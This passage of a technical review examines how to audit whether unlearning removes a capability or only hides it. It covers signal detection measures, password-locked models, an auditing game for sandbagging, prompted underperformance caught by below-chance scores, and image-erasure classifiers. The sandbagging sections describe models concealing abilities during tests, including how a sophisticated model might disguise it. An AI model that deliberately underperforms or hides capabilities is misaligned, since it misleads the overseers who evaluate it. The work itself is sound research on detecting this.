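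An AUC of 0.815 is closer to a full recovery than a partial one. In a parallel set of 30 models, the AUC was 0.853 before suppression, 0.504 after it and 0.820 once the bias term was restored. The network was never a perfect detector, because A and B share a line. An input with A at 0.3 and no B makes the same contribution to h as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, so no decoder can tell the two apart.

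Nothing in the training objective required B's detector to stop working. If t is the true value of B and y is the output, the objective for B is

(y − t)²/16 + y²

which is smallest when y = t/17. A detector that is seventeen times quieter therefore satisfies the penalty perfectly, and scaling B's output down by 17 left the AUC at 0.853.

Samanta and colleagues also tested a case where B is truly gone, using the same 30 models. They erased B's direction from h, and since the features are statistically independent, nothing in h then depended on B. The output AUC was 0.499, practically the same as the 0.504 for the hidden target. The two cases separate only with the original bias term in place, when the AUC is 0.499 for the erased target and 0.820 for the hidden one. Because A lies on the same line as B, erasing the direction also raised the average squared error on A from 0.020 to 0.046, whereas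 suppression didn't affect A at all. When features overlap like this, a developer who insists on unchanged performance elsewhere favours edits that hide the target.

### Why an audit needs inputs without the target

Restoring a bias term is one way to make a silent output respond again. Samanta and colleagues tried another, replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, so that a score of −0.7 gives an output of 0.7. Suppression had made most scores negative, so this change raises B's output for most inputs.

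On inputs that contain B, the two changes reduced the average squared error by nearly the same amount, from 0.397 in the suppressed models to 0.223 after restoring the bias term and 0.229 with the absolute value. Anyone who tested only on these inputs would report both changes as successful recoveries.

On inputs without B, the error was 0.0014 with the restored bias term and 0.912 with the absolute value. The absolute-value models gave B an average output of 0.766 when the input was empty. Their AUC was 0.159, so an input without B usually produced a higher output for B than an input with it.

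The algebra shows why. Let m be the strength of a feature, b now be B's bias term, and q be the amount by which B raises its own score. In all 100 models, q was positive. B alone gives a score of b + qm, and A alone gives b − qm. If both scores are negative, their absolute values are −b − qm for B and −b + qm for A, so A produces the larger output. When the researchers compared inputs containing only A with inputs containing only B, the AUC was exactly 0 in every model.

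As with the reversed weights in the idealised classifier, an AUC this low shows that the score still carries information about B. But the altered network is useless as a detector of B, and its higher output on B-present inputs is not evidence of recovery. Any system can reach a hit rate of 100% by reporting the target every time, so without the false-alarm rate, an auditor can't tell whether an intervention has brought back a capability or has only made the model more likely to give one answer regardless of the input.

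The same trap exists in language models. Suppose an auditor adds a positive constant Δ to the bias term of one word. If the word had probability p, it now has

p' = e^Δ p / (1 + (e^Δ − 1)p)

which is larger than p whatever the model has learned. In a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, Samanta and colleagues raised the average probability of a suppressed symbol from 0.0031 to 0.0035 this way. They don't count it as a recovery, because they had no matching test on sequences where the symbol didn't belong.

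The AUC also depends on the choice of target-absent inputs. With the bias term restored, it was 0.946 for B alone against A alone, 0.840 when B appeared among unrelated features and the target-absent inputs had the same sort of background, and 0.815 on the full mixture of inputs. An auditor who reports a single AUC should therefore say what the target-absent inputs were. If the target is a painter's style, for example, pictures by close imitators would make a much harder test than photographs of cars.

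### When restoring the bias term fails

The result depends on the ReLU. Samanta and colleagues repeated the experiment with GELU, a smooth function that shrinks negative scores but doesn't set them all to zero. Suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the AUC only from 0.853 to 0.851. An audit based on the size of the output would have missed the target almost entirely, while one based on ranking would have found it without any intervention. Restoring the bias term made the output larger but left the AUC at 0.851.

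When the model had an extra trainable layer between encoder and output, restoring the old bias term recovered little. Suppression lowered the AUC from 0.787 to 0.509, and restoring the bias term raised it only to 0.538. Restoring the output weights as well raised it to 0.688. The rest of the change was in the middle layer, which neither repair restored, so a failed restoration can mean only that the auditor restored the wrong part.

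The loss of B was most thorough when the encoder was free to change during suppression. The length of B's direction in h shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias term gave an AUC of 0.501. The AUC of a linear probe, a simple predictor trained to detect B from h, fell from 0.867 to 0.511. A more flexible probe built from decision trees fell from 0.931 to 0.722, which was still high enough to show that B remained in h. Adding a little random noise to h lowered this probe's AUC to 0.502, although the same noise had barely affected it before suppression (0.915), so the remaining trace of B was very faint.

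Surprisingly, the shrinkage came from training the other 15 outputs. When the researchers took models with B already suppressed, unfroze the encoder and trained only those outputs, B's length fell to 0.0025. Training only B's output, penalty included, left the length at 0.176. When the researchers set B to zero in every training input, the length stayed at exactly 0.2.

They explain this with a short calculation. B is independent of the other features, so for the other outputs it is just noise. Let v be B's direction in h, σ² its variance and n the number of outputs. If the rest of the network stays fixed and responds linearly, the error on the other outputs is

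L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv

where H measures how strongly h affects those outputs. Any part of v that reaches them adds to the error, so training shrinks it. The network gains accuracy by losing B.

This mechanism works only if B is present in the inputs while the network trains on everything else. A typical retain set excludes the target, so it is closer to the version where B was always zero and its direction survived intact. Including the target in the retain set might not help remove it, though, because real concepts are rarely independent, and when one helps to predict another, training on the second may preserve the first.

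Recovery was not always high in networks with frozen encoders, either. In 30 models that had learned their own arrangement of features beforehand, suppression lowered the AUC from 0.795 to 0.540, and restoring the bias term raised it only to 0.658.

### Planting hidden capabilities in language models

Researchers can't trace every feature through a language model with billions of parameters, but they can plant a capability and so know that it is there. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned models to give strong answers when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. Such a model seems to lack the capability until the password is added. Since the password gives no help with the task, the strong answers that follow must come from a capability the model had all along.

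Locked models can therefore serve as positive controls, and models that never learned the capability can serve as negative controls. An auditor can estimate the audit's hit rate by running it on a set of locked models without using the passwords.

The planting can fail, so each positive control needs a check. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (sandbagging means concealing an ability during tests), Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) required a locked model to score at least ten percentage points higher on some task with its password than without it, and the difference had to be statistically significant on 100 questions. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviours. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger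 it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. Only seven passed. If the other six lacked their planted behaviours, a flawless audit would flag seven of the 13, and someone who trusted the labels would report a hit rate of 54%.

Researchers can plant facts as well as skills. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) trains models on invented 16-character secrets, then adds refusal training in four steps, each covering another type of request. An auditor can use such a series to see how the hit rate falls as the secrets become better hidden. False alarms are also very unlikely, because a model that has never seen a secret has practically no chance of producing it. They are more likely with skills, since a model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by luck.

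The auditing game that Taylor and colleagues ran at the UK AI Security Institute with outside partners is a rare experiment that recorded both the auditors' misses and their false alarms. One team prepared five models, two of them locked and three benign, and another team had to find the locked ones without knowing how many there were or how they had been made. In the first phase, the auditors could read transcripts, try prompts and inspect internal activity. They caught one of the two locked models and wrongly flagged all three benign ones. In the second phase, they could also train the models. They caught the locked model they had missed but no longer flagged the one they had caught before, and they still wrongly flagged two of the three benign models.

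| | Locked models flagged | Benign models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, no training allowed | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Phase 2, training allowed | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

Five models are far too few to estimate the rates, as the paper acknowledges. One hit out of two is compatible with a true hit rate from 1% to 99%, and three false alarms out of three are compatible with a true false-alarm rate from 29% to 100%. The individual mistakes are more informative. One of the benign models was a copy of the auditors' small trusted reference model, padded with layers that do nothing. The auditors gave it a 95% chance of sandbagging, partly because they expected a model of its apparent size to perform better. The rules may also have affected their threshold. To win, they had to give every locked model a probability of at least 90%, and the paper suggests that they may have exaggerated their confidence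 for this reason.

The game also left out the comparison that matters most for unlearning, between models with a hidden capability and models that have lost it. The rules allowed a benign model to lose no more than five percentage points on any task, because the organisers had no reliable way to verify that a weakened model had lost a capability. All three benign models therefore showed roughly what they could do. An audit of unlearning must correctly identify models that have lost a capability, and its false-alarm rate on those could be quite different.

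### From planted cases to real ones

A hit rate measured on locked models probably overstates how often an audit would detect capabilities still hidden in unlearned ones. Locking trains the model to give strong answers whenever the password appears, so it gives the capability regular practice that unlearning does not. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that capabilities hidden for other reasons may be less prominent inside the model and may depend on context in more complicated ways than the presence of a password. They also found, in small models trained on a toy task, that a lock present from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to undo as one added by fine-tuning, which is how most planted models get their lock.

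The error can also go the other way, making hidden capabilities look harder to detect than they would be after failed unlearning. In the auditing game, a team was trying to defeat the auditors, which a developer whose unlearning method works badly is not doing. The two locked models had learned to imitate a real, weaker model, including its mistakes. A model that hides its target by accident may leave more obvious signs, such as garbled answers on a single topic.

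The small number of planted models also limits the evidence. *Did you lie?* (2026) surveys the models available for this kind of research. It lists at least five password-locked models from Greenblatt and colleagues, most with around seven billion parameters, and 56 models in AuditBench, which share 14 hidden behaviours. An audit that found the hidden capability in all five of five password-locked models could still have a true hit rate as low as 48%. Finding all 14 AuditBench behaviours would raise that lower limit to 77%, but only for behaviours similar to those 14.

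The autoencoder is even further from real systems. Its features are independent by design, the researchers know which input is the target, and restoring the bias term requires a copy of the old value, which an outside auditor seldom has. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that unlearning works the same way in large language models. Their network and BiasShift provide counterexamples. A single model that scores 0% on a class it can still recognise refutes the rule that a capability is gone if it no longer appears in the output, but it doesn't show how often that rule fails in models with billions of parameters.

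## What a language model's answers reveal

Many auditors can only send a model questions and read its answers. The simplest summary is the share of correct answers, but it can badly understate how well a model tells two things apart. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the same request in a fresh conversation. Llama 3.1 405B was better than GPT-5.2 at separating the requests it would refuse from the ones it would answer (d' of 3.29 against 2.40). Yet only 80.0% of Llama's predictions were right, against 88.9% of GPT-5.2's, because Llama predicted refusal far too readily (c was −0.86). The standard formulas give an accuracy of about 95% for the same d' with a neutral criterion.

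An unlearned model is more likely to have the opposite bias, against giving the target response. The auditor would like a simple way to undo that bias, such as a different instruction. Several studies have measured how well such methods work, but only in ordinary models, not unlearned ones.

### What instructions and settings change

A system prompt is a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of detail. Ten open-weight models received 850 requests, and three frontier models received only 28 to 30 because of cost. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit, and refusing a safe one counted as a false alarm.

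The criterion averaged 0.553 under prompts that told the model to answer directly and 0.302 under prompts that told it to refuse, and it was higher under the direct prompts in all 13 models. d' changed less, from 2.46 under the direct prompts to 2.25 under prompts to rely on evidence, and most other differences in d' between prompts were not significant. More detailed instructions lowered the criterion from 0.506 to 0.363 without reliably changing d'.

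In a model with a d' of 2.4, moving c from 0.553 to 0.302 would raise the refusal rate from about 74% to 82% for unsafe requests and from about 4% to 7% for safe ones. Someone who tested only unsafe requests might wrongly conclude that the second prompt had made the model better at telling them from safe ones.

Part of the difference in d' may be an artefact. Gupta and Tanwisuth assume equal spreads, which would give a slope of 1, but Cacioli's study of trivia answers found slopes between 0.52 and 0.84. With a slope of 0.6, raising c by 0.25 raises the ordinary d' by about 0.13 even if the curves of evidence do not move. The prompts to answer directly fit this pattern, with the highest criterion and a relatively high d', although the slope for refusals may differ from the slope for trivia. The refusal rates also contain some labelling error. A small language model did most of the labelling,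 and a human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 responses.

An auditor could use such prompts to try to bring out a hidden target, but their effect is small. In the Van Gogh example, the criterion of the classifier with the hidden target had risen by 3.53. Lowering it by 0.25 would raise the hit rate only from 2.0% to 3.6%. So if a friendly instruction fails to bring the target back, that is weak evidence that the target is gone.

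Instructions can also lower sensitivity. When Cacioli told two models to be cautious about trivia questions, they refused 10.6% and 8.0% of them. The criterion moved by at most 0.11, while sensitivity (d_a) fell by 0.11 to 0.25. Changing the temperature also moved both, across 168,000 answers. A person who becomes more cautious still sees the same stimulus, but a model at a different temperature writes different answers, so the evidence changes along with the criterion.

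Cacioli also compared Llama-3-8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The two measures of sensitivity disagreed: d_a barely changed, from 1.45 to 1.39, but the AUC fell from 0.836 to 0.773, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Since c went from −1.92 to −2.40, d_a alone would suggest that tuning had changed only the criterion. If the evidence were normally distributed, a d_a of 1.39 would go with an AUC of about 0.84, so the tuned model's evidence must have some other distribution. An auditor who compares a model before and after unlearning could find the same disagreement. The AUC is then the safer measure, because it doesn't assume any particular distribution.

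Dong and colleagues tried to place the criterion on a scale that is the same for every model. Their test, FlipAct, has 1,880 questions that each describe a physical state and a tool, and ask whether using the tool is wise. A humidifier helps in a very dry room and does harm in a wet one. If the state is v steps from normal and the tool moves it by t steps, the evidence for using the tool is

E = |v| − |v + t|

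which is how much closer to normal the tool brings the room. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's share of "Yes" answers:

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(E − τ)))

The slope a measures sensitivity, and τ, the evidence at which the curve crosses one half, measures the criterion.

Of the 44 open models fitted, 21 had a criterion that could be estimated precisely with reasoning switched off, and 18 of those were biased against answering "Yes". Two same-sized releases of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. The exact values call for some caution because the models' answers depended on whether a tool helped or harmed but hardly on how much. Nine of the 21 also never answered "Yes" more than half the time, so their crossing points are extrapolations.

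A reluctant model may need more evidence than others, or it may just favour the word "No". To separate the two, Dong and colleagues also asked reversed questions, such as whether using the tool was a mistake, so that "No" now meant using it. If τ_d is the threshold on the evidence and b is the preference for "No", then

original wording: τ = τ_d + b

reversed wording: τ = τ_d − b

Half the sum is the threshold, and half the difference is the preference. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, nearly all the reluctance came from a preference for the word. The other 12 were reluctant even apart from that preference.

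Asking opposite questions would also work when testing whether a capability has been removed, such as the ability to recognise Van Gogh's paintings. If a model answers "No" both when an auditor asks whether a painting is by Van Gogh and when the auditor asks whether it is by someone else, neither answer is evidence about whether the model recognises the painter.

An auditor also has to measure the criterion on the target's own subject rather than on another one. Across models, τ had almost no correlation with c on three of four outside benchmarks.

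Developers can shift a model's criterion with less effect on its sensitivity than auditors can. A fine-tuning experiment by Dong and colleagues shifted the criterion with no significant change in sensitivity, and the AUC on five outside benchmarks stayed within 0.02 of its old value. No instruction or temperature setting that an auditor can apply from outside has separated the two so well.

### Forced choice

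An auditor who can't undo a raised criterion can instead ask a question that the criterion doesn't affect. In a two-alternative forced choice, the model receives one item with the target and one without, and has to pick the one with the target. It can do this by comparing the evidence from the two items. BiasShift, the edit that subtracts 15 points from a class's score, lowers that score equally for both items, so the result of the comparison doesn't change.

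The expected score follows from the two curves of evidence. If each has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two items' evidence has a mean of d' and a standard deviation of √2, because both items vary. The model is right whenever the difference is above zero, so

proportion correct = Φ(d' / √2)

d' = √2 × z(proportion correct)

The first line is also the formula for the AUC. The edited Van Gogh classifier labels only 2% of Van Goghs correctly, but it would pick the Van Gogh out of 98.6% of pairs if the target is hidden and 50% if it is gone. With m alternatives, the target has to beat m − 1 rivals, and the proportion correct becomes

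∫ φ(x − d') Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

where φ is the height of the normal curve.

According to the theory, yes/no questions and forced choice should give the same d', but in blindsight they don't. People with damage to the primary visual cortex may report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet choose correctly more often than chance when they have to pick between two alternatives. *The nature of blindsight*, a review, reports that patients reach a higher sensitivity in forced choice even after the √2 correction, so a cautious criterion for saying "yes" can't alone explain the gap.

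Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same pattern in two macaques with damage on one side of the visual cortex, using identical stimuli in both tasks. Faint stimuli in the unaffected half of the visual field produced no such gap, so it is less likely to be an artefact of the method. The paper likens the monkeys to G.Y., a well-studied patient. However, *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* notes that some researchers still attribute apparent blindsight to response bias.

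Blindsight suggests that a person can use information to choose between two things even when they can't use it to report on one. This matters for audits because a low d' on yes/no questions is already corrected for bias, so an auditor might treat it as final. Whether unlearning ever leaves a language model in a similar state is an open question, and adding a forced-choice test to the yes/no test would be an easy way to find out.

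A gap between the two tests can also have a more ordinary cause. Cacioli gave three models 2,000 trivia questions with four options each. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 97.5% right, which corresponds to a d' of 3.31. On average, the forced-choice d' was 1.9 higher than the d_a calculated from the models' confidence in their own free answers.

Much of this probably comes from the choice of wrong answers. In free answering, the wrong answers are the model's own errors, to which it assigns high probability. When Cacioli compared the log-probabilities of correct answers with those of the model's own errors, d_a was about 0 in most conditions. With randomly chosen wrong answers, it was between 1.7 and 3.4. An auditor can therefore produce almost any d' by making the wrong options easier or harder to rule out. The auditor should give the same options to a model that never learned the capability, to measure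 how well it can score through general knowledge and elimination.

### Multiple-choice accuracy at chance and below it

Forced choice removes the effect of a bias against naming the target, but a model can still be biased towards one position or letter. If the right answer is equally likely to appear under each of m letters, a model that ignores the content scores 1/m on average, whichever letter it favours. A model that can recognise the right answer gets the same score if its bias towards one letter is strong enough to determine every choice.

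Even a preference for one option that strong evidence sometimes overrides can hide much of a model's ability. A model with a d' of 1 should score 76% on a two-option test if it favors neither option. If it instead picks A unless the evidence for B is greater by at least 2.83, it will be right on 99.7% of the questions where A is correct and 9.8% of those where B is, or 54.7% on average. The forced-choice formula converts that score to a d' of 0.17.

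To recover the true value, the auditor can treat the answer "A" as the response. The hit rate H is the share of "A" answers when A is correct, and the false-alarm rate F is the share when B is correct, here 99.7% and 90.2%. Then

d' = (z(H) − z(F)) / √2

which gives about 1 again. This needs no extra questions, only a record of which letter was right each time. It fails when the preference is so strong that the model never picks B. An auditor with access to the probabilities of the two letters can then check whether A's probability rises when A is correct.

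Accuracy reliably below chance is much more informative. A model can reliably miss the right answer more often than it would by guessing only if its choices depend on where the right answer is. Clinicians have long used this to detect patients who feign memory loss. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half of a two-option test right, so a score far below half means the person recognised the answers and avoided them. The test seldom flags an honest patient, but it misses many who feign, because most of them don't score that low.

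Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested the idea on three small language models in 24,000 trials. The questions covered physics, law, psychology and economics, and each had ten options, so chance was 10%. When the prompt told the models to underperform, none fell significantly below chance in any subject. Two mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, followed it by choosing E or F for 58% of its answers. Its accuracy in physics fell from 27.4% to 16.6%, but rose by 32.7 percentage points on the questions where E was correct.

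A more precise instruction, to pick the option least likely to be correct, lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score in economics from its usual 54.6% to 2.4%. Phi-3.5-mini scored 3.0%. Each subject had about 167 questions of this kind, so 2.4% is four right answers, and a model that guessed would score that low about once in 7,000 attempts. Both models evidently had enough information to identify the right answers and avoid them.

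Llama-3-8B couldn't do this. Under the same instruction it scored 34.3% in psychology, though it normally got 57.6% right and so knew many of the answers it had to avoid. *The nature of blindsight* describes a similar failure in G.Y., who could report the direction of an arrow he wasn't aware of but fell to chance when he had to name the opposite direction. So an auditor can ask a model for the least likely answer and treat a score far below chance as evidence of knowledge, but a score at or above chance doesn't show that the knowledge is missing.

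Unlearned models may score below chance without any such instruction, because gradient ascent specifically makes the right answers less likely. To avoid the right answers, the model has to keep some link between each question and its answer, so a developer could mistake a score of 5% on a four-option test for an especially thorough removal when it is evidence that this link remains.

A below-chance score has two other possible explanations, which need to be ruled out first. If the options always appear in the same order, as they did in Cacioli's test, a model that favours a letter that is rarely correct will score below chance without knowing anything. Shuffling the options solves this. Test writers also choose wrong options that sound plausible, so even a model that never learned the material may score below 1/m. That model's score is therefore a better baseline.

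A shift towards certain answer letters can itself be a warning sign. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a follow-up study, points out that the shift may remain visible when a model keeps its accuracy at a believable level, but that a sufficiently sophisticated model could also imitate a normal spread of letters.

### Supplying part of the answer

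Open questions have a weakness of their own. A model writes its answer one piece at a time, so the probability of the full answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(frame) × P(name | frame)

The frame is the routine wording before the informative part of an answer, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning can make the answer disappear just by making the model less likely to produce the frame.

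Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that this is largely what happens. They used the TOFU benchmark and made Llama-2-7b-chat unlearn ten invented authors. During unlearning, the loss grew faster on the frame than on the names. The questions asking for an author's full name all had much the same form, as did their answers, which gave the training an easy pattern to suppress.

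To check the explanation, they added the frame to the prompt and left only the name for the model to write. The unlearned model produced the right name in about 90% of cases, even at stages where it no longer gave the name when asked the plain question. An output counted only if it contained the exact full name, such as "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti". A model that had never learned the names would hardly ever guess one, so false alarms should be rare, and the result is strong evidence that the names were only hidden. However, the forget set has only ten authors, so getting one more or one fewer name right changes the rate noticeably.

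Yoon and colleagues got a different result when they reworded the questions about names in many ways before unlearning. With the frame supplied, the model still gave 30% of the names after 25 steps of unlearning, and none at the later stages they tested. The varied questions apparently made the training act on the names themselves. The names could be gone, or the second factor could now be as suppressed as the first.

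An auditor should not test only with the wording that the developer used for unlearning. Supplying part of the answer is a powerful test as long as that part doesn't reveal the rest. The more of a name the prompt contains, the more easily a model that never learned the name can complete it, so the auditor should give such a model the same prompts for comparison.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

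Sampling many answers can still miss a suppressed one. If an answer doesn't appear in 1,000 samples, the auditor can conclude only that its probability is likely below 0.3%. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three models with seven to nine billion parameters. In 7.2% of the questions, none of the samples was correct, yet a probe that read the model's internal activity ranked the right answer above every wrong one.

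They therefore define knowledge by ranking and not by production. For one question, take every pair of a right and a wrong answer, and let S be any score that the model can supply for an answer. Then

K = share of pairs in which S(right answer) > S(wrong answer)

K is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a question doesn't change K, so K is as independent of the criterion as forced choice is.

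K is almost the same as the AUC when right answers are treated as the target-present cases and wrong answers as the target-absent ones. The AUC counts a tie as half a win, while K counts it as a loss. More importantly, researchers usually compute the AUC over all questions together but compute K separately for each question.

Suppose the right and wrong answers to an obscure question have log-probabilities of −10 and −12, and those to an easy question have −2 and −4. The model ranks both pairs correctly, so K is 1. The pooled AUC is only 0.75, because the right answer to the obscure question scores lower than the wrong answer to the easy one. An auditor who pooled the questions would therefore underestimate the model's knowledge.

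The result also depends on which score is used. Gekhman and colleagues compared the probability that a model would write an answer with the probability that it would label the answer correct when prompted to check it. Checking gave a higher K for every model and every type of question. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B had a 76% chance of writing "BMW" and almost no chance of writing the correct answer, "Volvo Buses". When prompted to check answers, it gave both "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group" a 98% chance of being correct. K for this question was 0.375 for writing and 0.625 for checking. If the tie counted as half a win, the AUC for checking would be 0.69.

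An auditor can apply both scores without access to the model's internals if the developer's service reports the probabilities. A model that no longer writes the target may still rank it well when checking answers, and this gap would be evidence that the capability is hidden. But Gekhman and colleagues found such gaps in ordinary models that nobody had tried to make forget anything, so the auditor also needs to know how large the gap was before the edit and how well a model that never learned the target ranks the same answers.

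## Classifiers that look for the target in generated images

An auditor who asks a language model for a fact can compare the answer with the right one. Pictures have no answer key, so the usual erasure score for an image generator relies on a classifier. Call the share of pictures in which the classifier finds the target the flagged share, or q. (Some papers report 1 − q instead.)

The classifier is a third observer, alongside the generator and the audit, and each image it classifies is one trial. Its hit rate, h, and false-alarm rate, f, are separate from the audit's.

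### The same score under different rules

The meaning of q depends on the rule for calling the target present, which varies between papers. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a picture as nude if NudeNet gives any of nine exposed body parts, including feet, bellies and armpits, a score above 0.45. *Concept Corrector* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also uses NudeNet, but with a cut-off of 0.5 and only for buttocks, breasts, genitals and anuses. A dressed person with bare feet can therefore count as nude under the first rule but not under the second.

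For painting styles, Li and colleagues accept a picture as a Van Gogh if his name is among a classifier's top ten predictions. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025; presented at CVPR 2026), a benchmark for erasure methods, uses the same classifier and gives its number of styles as 129. A classifier that ranked the styles at random would put the right name in the top ten 7.8% of the time and in first place 0.8% of the time. Meng and colleagues instead use CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. They compare each picture with three texts, describing an image in the artist's style, an authentic image and an image in an unknown style, and take the best match. None of the texts names another painter, so a picture in Gauguin's style might well be classified as a Van Gogh.

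Rules for objects differ in the same way. Li and colleagues require the right label to be the classifier's first guess, while *Beyond Prompt Attacks* accepts it anywhere in the top five. A newer approach is to put a yes/no question to a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) ask such a model whether the picture shows the unwanted content and flag the picture if "yes" has a probability above 0.5.

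The published scores differ accordingly. After the erasure method ESD has removed Van Gogh's style, Li and colleagues find the style in 10.0% of pictures and Meng and colleagues find it in 85.5%. For nudity, Li and colleagues flag 31.5% of pictures after ESD and 42.0% under the strongest setting of SLD, a method that steers generation without changing the weights. Meng and colleagues flag 45.0% after ESD and 3.5% under SLD, which reverses the ranking. The two papers also used different prompts and different versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator (1.4 and 2.1), so the rules don't explain the whole of each gap, and nobody can tell from the scores alone how much they do explain.

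The score also needs a baseline, because a generator that has lost nothing can appear to have lost a lot. Li and colleagues kept only prompts for which the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 had produced the target in all five pictures. When they tested the same generator again on those prompts, its erasure rate (1 − q) was 25% for nudity and 32% for tench, a fish. Some prompts had evidently passed the screening by luck, since a prompt that produces the target 75% of the time has a 24% chance of doing so five times in a row. Forget-Me-Not, one of the methods compared, scored 26% on nudity, which would look like a modest success without the 25% baseline.

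### Correcting for the classifier's errors

Let p be the share of pictures that really contain the target. The classifier flags a share h of those and a share f of the rest, so

q = p·h + (1 − p)·f

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (h − f)

Suppose the classifier flags 3% of an edited generator's pictures. If h is 0.80 and f is 0.02, the true share is 0.01/0.78, or 1.3%. If h is 0.40 and f is 0.005, it is 0.025/0.395, or 6.3%. So the true share could be less than half the reported figure or more than twice as large. When q is smaller than f, the formula gives a negative number, which suggests that the flagged pictures could all be false alarms.

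The correction depends on accurate estimates of h and f. If a classifier flags four of 200 target-free pictures, an auditor would estimate f at 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 5%. With h fixed at 0.80, p could then be between zero and about 3%.

Chen and colleagues measured how often several classifiers agreed with people. Three experts labelled each of 8,015 pictures from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the majority decided whether the picture showed nudity, violence or horror. The paper gives each classifier's accuracy, hit rate and F1 score (a combination of the hit rate and the share of flagged pictures that are correct), which together determine the false-alarm rate. The table below shows the results for horror, and its last column applies the formula for q to an imaginary batch. MHSC is a classifier trained specifically on unsafe pictures.

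| Classifier | h | f | d' | q if 10% of pictures show horror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 48% | 15% | 1.01 | 18% |
| Yes/no question to a vision-language model | 95% | 13% | 2.75 | 21% |
| MHSC | 16% | 3% | 0.95 | 4% |

CLIP and MHSC have similar d' values, so they are about equally good at telling horror from other pictures. They differ mainly in where they place the cut-off, and this alone makes CLIP flag 18% of the same batch in which MHSC flags 4%. MHSC would also barely register a perfect erasure, because the share it flags would fall only from 3.9% to 2.6% if every horror picture disappeared from the batch.

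The vision-language model is much better than either, but it would still flag 13% of pictures from a generator that never drew any horror. All of those flags would be false alarms, so it would be a mistake to read the 13% as a leak.

Comparing the edited generator with the unedited one removes part of the problem. If the classifier makes errors at the same rates on both, h cancels out:

p_edited / p_unedited = (q_edited − f) / (q_unedited − f)

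Chen and colleagues use a simpler version, the erasure proportion, 1 − q_edited/q_unedited. This amounts to setting f to zero, so when an edit lowers q, any false alarms make the reduction look smaller than it was.

The auditor still has to measure f, ideally on pictures from a generator that never learned the target. For nudity, an auditor can't assume that Stable Diffusion 2.1 is such a generator, even though its developers used a classifier to filter unsafe pictures out of the training data. Chen and colleagues found that it produced only 3.9% fewer pictures flagged for nudity than version 1.4. The filter may have missed too much, or false alarms may be too common for the difference to show. It is more practical to prompt the edited generator for similar scenes without the target, such as clothed people in the same poses, and have a person check that the target is absent.

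### One set of pictures, three detectors

*Beyond Prompt Attacks* ran different detectors on the same pictures, so neither the prompts nor the generator can explain differences between their results. The 1.4% flagged share for nudity after the closed-form edit RECE comes from this audit. It generated 1,500 pictures each from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and several edited versions, using four explicit prompts such as "a naked woman". NudeNet, with a cut-off of 0.5, looked for exposed body parts, and a second, unrelated detector classified each picture as a whole. The audit repeated the test with 931 prompts from the sexual category of I2P, a collection of prompts that people had written for image generators. These prompts seldom ask for nudity outright but may produce it anyway.

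*Beyond Prompt Attacks* reports these flagged shares:

| Generator | NudeNet, explicit prompts | Whole-image detector, explicit prompts | NudeNet, I2P | Whole-image detector, I2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.2% | 44.3% | 19.7% | 22.2% |
| SLD | 85.5% | 43.1% | 14.1% | 17.9% |
| UCE | 16.4% | 20.2% | 9.9% | 15.5% |
| ESD | 9.8% | 3.5% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| RECE | 1.4% | not given | 1.4% | 4.3% |

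On the explicit prompts, both detectors rank the four generators in the same order. This agreement is reassuring but not overwhelming evidence, because two unrelated rankings of four generators would match by chance one time in 24. The detectors give different estimates of how much nudity each method removes. UCE leaves 19% of the original nudity by NudeNet's count and 46% by the other detector's.

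A third detector, based on CLIP, flagged between 29% and 99% of pictures where NudeNet flagged between 0.8% and 18%, but it ranked the generators in the same order. The paper also measured how often detectors agreed on individual pictures and found a Cohen's kappa of at most 0.21, where 0 means two detectors agree no more often than by chance and 1 means they always agree.

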